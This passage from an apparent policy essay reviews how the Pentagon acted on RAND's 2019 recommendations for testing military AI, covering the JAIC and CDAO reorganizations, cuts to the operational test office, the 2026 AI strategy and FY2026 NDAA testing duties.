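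Some battlefield AI entered service before then. In March 2025, DARPA referred to "currently deployed, AI-enabled battlefield systems," and SABER's targets are vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA gave no numbers, and its phrase could include older systems such as Patriot. This is consistent with RAND's forecast for operational AI, which only widespread deployment before the end of 2029 would contradict. It isn't evidence for or against the forecast for enterprise AI, whose five-year period ended in December 2024.

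Widespread early use would show that RAND was too cautious about timing, but not that the systems were safe, because a military can field a system that nobody has proved safe. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who runs SABER, said in 2025 that no well-developed capability existed to check deployed battlefield AI for vulnerabilities under operational conditions. By his account, the US military fielded AI before it had a good way to test how easily an enemy could deceive it.

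## The recommendations on testing and what the Pentagon did

Tarraf and colleagues ended with 11 recommendations, four "strategic" ones that needed a major institutional effort and seven smaller "tactical" ones. Two deal with testing. In S-2, they asked the department to work with industry and universities to advance "the science and practice of VVT&E of AI systems." In T-5, they asked it to include a testing budget in every AI effort it funds.

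### Science and practice together

The science in S-2 is the missing theory, which would tell an engineer how much confidence a proof or a test result deserves. The practice is the standards, guidelines and working habits that testers need for systems already in the field. The authors divided the work as follows:

- **DARPA and the armed services' laboratories** would lay the scientific foundations.
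- **The JAIC** would set guidelines, spread good practice, coordinate the whole effort and keep Congress informed.
- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)**, the federal measurement agency, would develop national standards.
- **Universities and companies** would join as partners, since they had the same problem.

The authors wrote that the theory would ideally come first, but organizations were already deploying AI, so they wanted practical guidelines in the meantime. That is sensible, but testers using guidelines written before the theory could know to try a launcher detector on foggy images without knowing whether a good score in one kind of fog carries over to another.

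### A budget for every project

Tarraf and colleagues called T-5 a "forcing function," meaning a rule that makes people do early what they would otherwise put off. A team with testing money from the first day has a reason to hire testers and plan trials while the design can still change. The version in the report's summary also covers "any critically needed testing infrastructure," which is important because a test range or a good simulator can cost more than one project can afford.

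The authors thought the rule would be fairly simple to implement, and it would be, partly because it requires so little. They did not set an amount, so the manager of a $10 million project could comply by setting aside $10,000. They also did not define adequate testing or name anyone who could stop a project that failed its tests.

One of the report's historical cases shows why the definition matters. In the 1970s DARPA funded a program to make computers recognize speech. People later disputed its results because nobody had fully specified the test procedure at the start.

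As an invented example of how such a dispute could arise, suppose a sponsor wants a system to understand 90 percent of sentences that use a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One team lets speakers combine the words freely. Another allows only a few sentence patterns, so that about 30 words can follow any given word. Both systems score 90 percent, but the second has a far easier task because it chooses among only about 30 words at each step. A written test procedure, agreed before the work began, would probably settle which team had met the goal, while more money for testing would not. T-5 would have been stronger if it had required such a procedure along with the budget.

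### Who could enforce it

The JAIC was in a poor position to lead any of this. Other parts of the department were supposed to coordinate with the JAIC on AI initiatives worth more than $15 million a year, but Tarraf and colleagues found that it could not direct their spending or halt their programs. It could list their projects, but even that was difficult because the department had no agreed way to decide what counted as an AI project. T-5 has the same problem because it applies to "all funded AI efforts," and someone would have to decide which efforts those are.

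S-2 therefore depended heavily on S-1, the recommendation to match the JAIC's powers to its mission. The authors offered two options. The first would give the JAIC authority over AI budgets and staff in the armed services, which would probably require help from Congress. They admitted that this went against a recent reform in which Congress had deliberately returned purchasing authority to the services. The second would create a council of the JAIC and the services, strengthen a central AI office in each service, and let the JAIC's director make a case to the deputy secretary's top management forum at least once a year. The deputy secretary could then issue orders that the JAIC had no authority to give.

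The authors also described a more modest role for the JAIC, mainly setting policy and standards and collecting best practices, but they expected slower progress with this approach. This role would have been enough for the guidelines in S-2, but it would not have made a reluctant service spend money on testing.

### The case for moving faster

Some of the report's evidence supports the opposite view. One interviewee wanted the department to accept more risk, and the case study on military software included a warning against fixating on process. The authors also allowed that having no capability could sometimes be worse than having one that fails. These points are serious because a team can spend its whole testing budget on paperwork while soldiers wait for a tool that would have helped them.

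But nobody can sensibly accept a risk without a rough idea of its size. Suppose an air base expects 10 incoming missiles and 200 flights by friendly aircraft. An AI defense system would stop six of the missiles but would sometimes fire at friendly aircraft. If it does so once in 1,000 flights, the base can expect 0.2 such mistakes, compared with ten if it does so once in 20. The commander should probably switch the system on in the first case and leave it off in the second.

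A short test is enough to tell the two cases apart. A system with an error rate of 1 in 20 has just under a 5 percent chance (0.95<sup>59</sup>) of getting through 59 independent trials without a mistake, while the better system has a 94 percent chance. The trials would have to be realistic, but 59 is far fewer than the 30,000 needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Urgency is therefore a good reason not to test a system exhaustively, but a weak reason to skip small, early tests. T-5 is only a recommendation to fund tests and does not require any system to pass them.

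### From the JAIC to a new AI office

The Pentagon welcomed the report politely. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, called it "a thorough and thoughtful critique," according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesperson, said the department and Congress had already reached some of the same conclusions and were taking "incremental steps" to let the JAIC do its job. Neither statement mentioned testing. The JAIC did get more money. Its initial funding was $93 million, and the request for fiscal 2020 was $268 million, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. But Shanahan was already talking about that growth in September 2019, three months before the report came out.

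Those statements are direct responses to RAND. Later official studies agreed with RAND on the general point, but that is weaker evidence of RAND's influence because many people were working on the same problem. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, called for better testing policies and tools in the department and more work on standards at NIST. In 2023 the National Academies urged the Air Force to put a senior leader in charge of AI testing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, studied the department's testing in 2024, and the Center for a New American Security published its report on AI testing in 2025.

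In 2022, the department closed the JAIC, which RAND had chosen to lead the work, and gave its duties to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes a 2021 memo meant to produce an "empowered" office. The new chief reported directly to the deputy secretary, which gave the office close to the visibility that Tarraf and colleagues had wanted for the JAIC.

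In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let it "move much more quickly." The change could help or hurt testing. The same under secretary oversees policy on developmental testing, so the AI staff and the testers now share a boss, but the AI office no longer reports directly to the person who can give orders to the services.

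Work on guidelines continued through the reorganizations. The CDAO published frameworks for planning AI tests in 2024, and the department's testing officials published their guidebook in 2025. These documents are close to the practical guidance that S-2 called for, but program managers can decline to follow the guidebook's advice.

### The operational test office after the 2025 cuts

RAND's authors wanted the JAIC to work closely with the Office of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges independently whether new weapons work in realistic use. Congress created that office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), the official reasons were that the office did redundant work that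 slowed the delivery of good systems, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

The best account of the results is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its breakdown by division adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. None of the divisions is specifically for AI. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites the same audit for a higher starting figure of 126. By January, the office had lost about half its civilian positions on the lower count and nearly two-thirds on the higher one.

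The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 over the same year, though GAO found that several factors contributed. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to watch, some in fields they did not know. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The department also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that managed its test data, and staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

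The office has especially limited oversight of programs that use a fast-track purchasing route, a natural choice for new technology. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110. Staff worried that the services might choose the fast track partly to avoid testing.

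None of this evidence is specific to AI. The service that buys an AI-enabled weapon can still test it thoroughly, and Hegseth may be right that some of the lost work was redundant. Warren and Norcross, both Democrats and critics of the cuts, wrote that the department had given them no analysis to support that view. They also noted that the department had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO audit of its testing policies. GAO wanted those policies to include practices such as involving testers early, so that useful weapons arrive sooner.

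### Speed in the 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. Under the heading "Speed Wins," Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy's goal is to put the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. At 1,000 trials a day, the 30,000 flawless trials in the earlier example would take all 30 days. The developer's pre-release tests could shorten the work, but they would rarely reproduce military conditions.

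Hegseth also ordered officials to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification," among other things. This reads more naturally as counting testing rules among the blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding." It could also mean removing obstacles to testing, which many testers would welcome. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

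The strategy does include a kind of testing. It calls for constant field experiments, with operator feedback "within days not years," and for better simulation. This fits the spiral development that Tarraf and colleagues described, and it will catch many faults that a laboratory would miss. It is less likely to catch faults that users can't see, such as a launcher the model never flagged. The strategy's measures of success include speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on the mission, but not failure rates.

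### Testing duties in law

The board can waive only non-statutory rules, so the testing duties that Congress writes into law now matter more. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law three weeks before the strategy appeared. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, reproduces the most relevant section. That section requires the head of the CDAO to lead a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures.

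| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all "major" AI systems |

This is the closest Congress has come to S-2, and it goes further in one respect by requiring assessments as well as guidelines. The section doesn't mention RAND, but it takes its definition of AI from section 238 of the 2019 act, the same section that led to RAND's study.

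It also has gaps. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting program with 200 operators would not be assessed, however dangerous it was. Systems still in research are exempt, although Tarraf and colleagues wanted testing to start at that stage. The list of required team members leaves out the operational test office. A model that entered service in early 2026 could be in use for almost two years before its assessment was due.

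Other parts of the act support testing, but one also encourages faster deployment. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the operational test office to do its legal duties, which Warren and Norcross argued was not happening. Another provision sets up a senior committee to write policy on evaluating advanced AI, according to LawAI, a research group on AI law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) describes a task force on "sandboxes," isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI. The task force is meant to speed up experiments and deployment.

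As of mid-October 2026, the full House had passed the act for fiscal 2027, but in the Senate it had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Draft text from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems.

### S-2 partly met, T-5 unmet

The department has partly met S-2. DARPA has funded research on assurance and robustness, although the theory is still incomplete, and the department has published guidelines. National standards have developed more slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST opened a platform in July 2026 that grades AI models in selected areas on private data. Keeping the data private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but a grade in a few areas is not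 yet a standard that a military tester could apply to a weapon.

Coordination is the weakest part. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI that February. The CDAO writes the central guidance on responsible AI, which covers safety and testing, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO found that the forum where they were supposed to settle problems still needed defined roles and a meeting schedule. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing this work had filled only three of its ten authorized positions. Tarraf and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the JAIC could not coordinate without authority, and its successor seems to be short of people as well.

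T-5 has not become a general rule. Neither the 2026 strategy nor Section 1533 requires every AI project to have a testing budget, and Section 904 protects the money of one office, not of individual projects. Many programs probably pay for AI testing, some generously. RAND found that the department's budgets did not show AI separately when it was a small part of a larger system, so outsiders can't tell how many programs do this. Test results have also become harder to see. By the end of July 2026 the operational test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) described members of Congress demanding an explanation.
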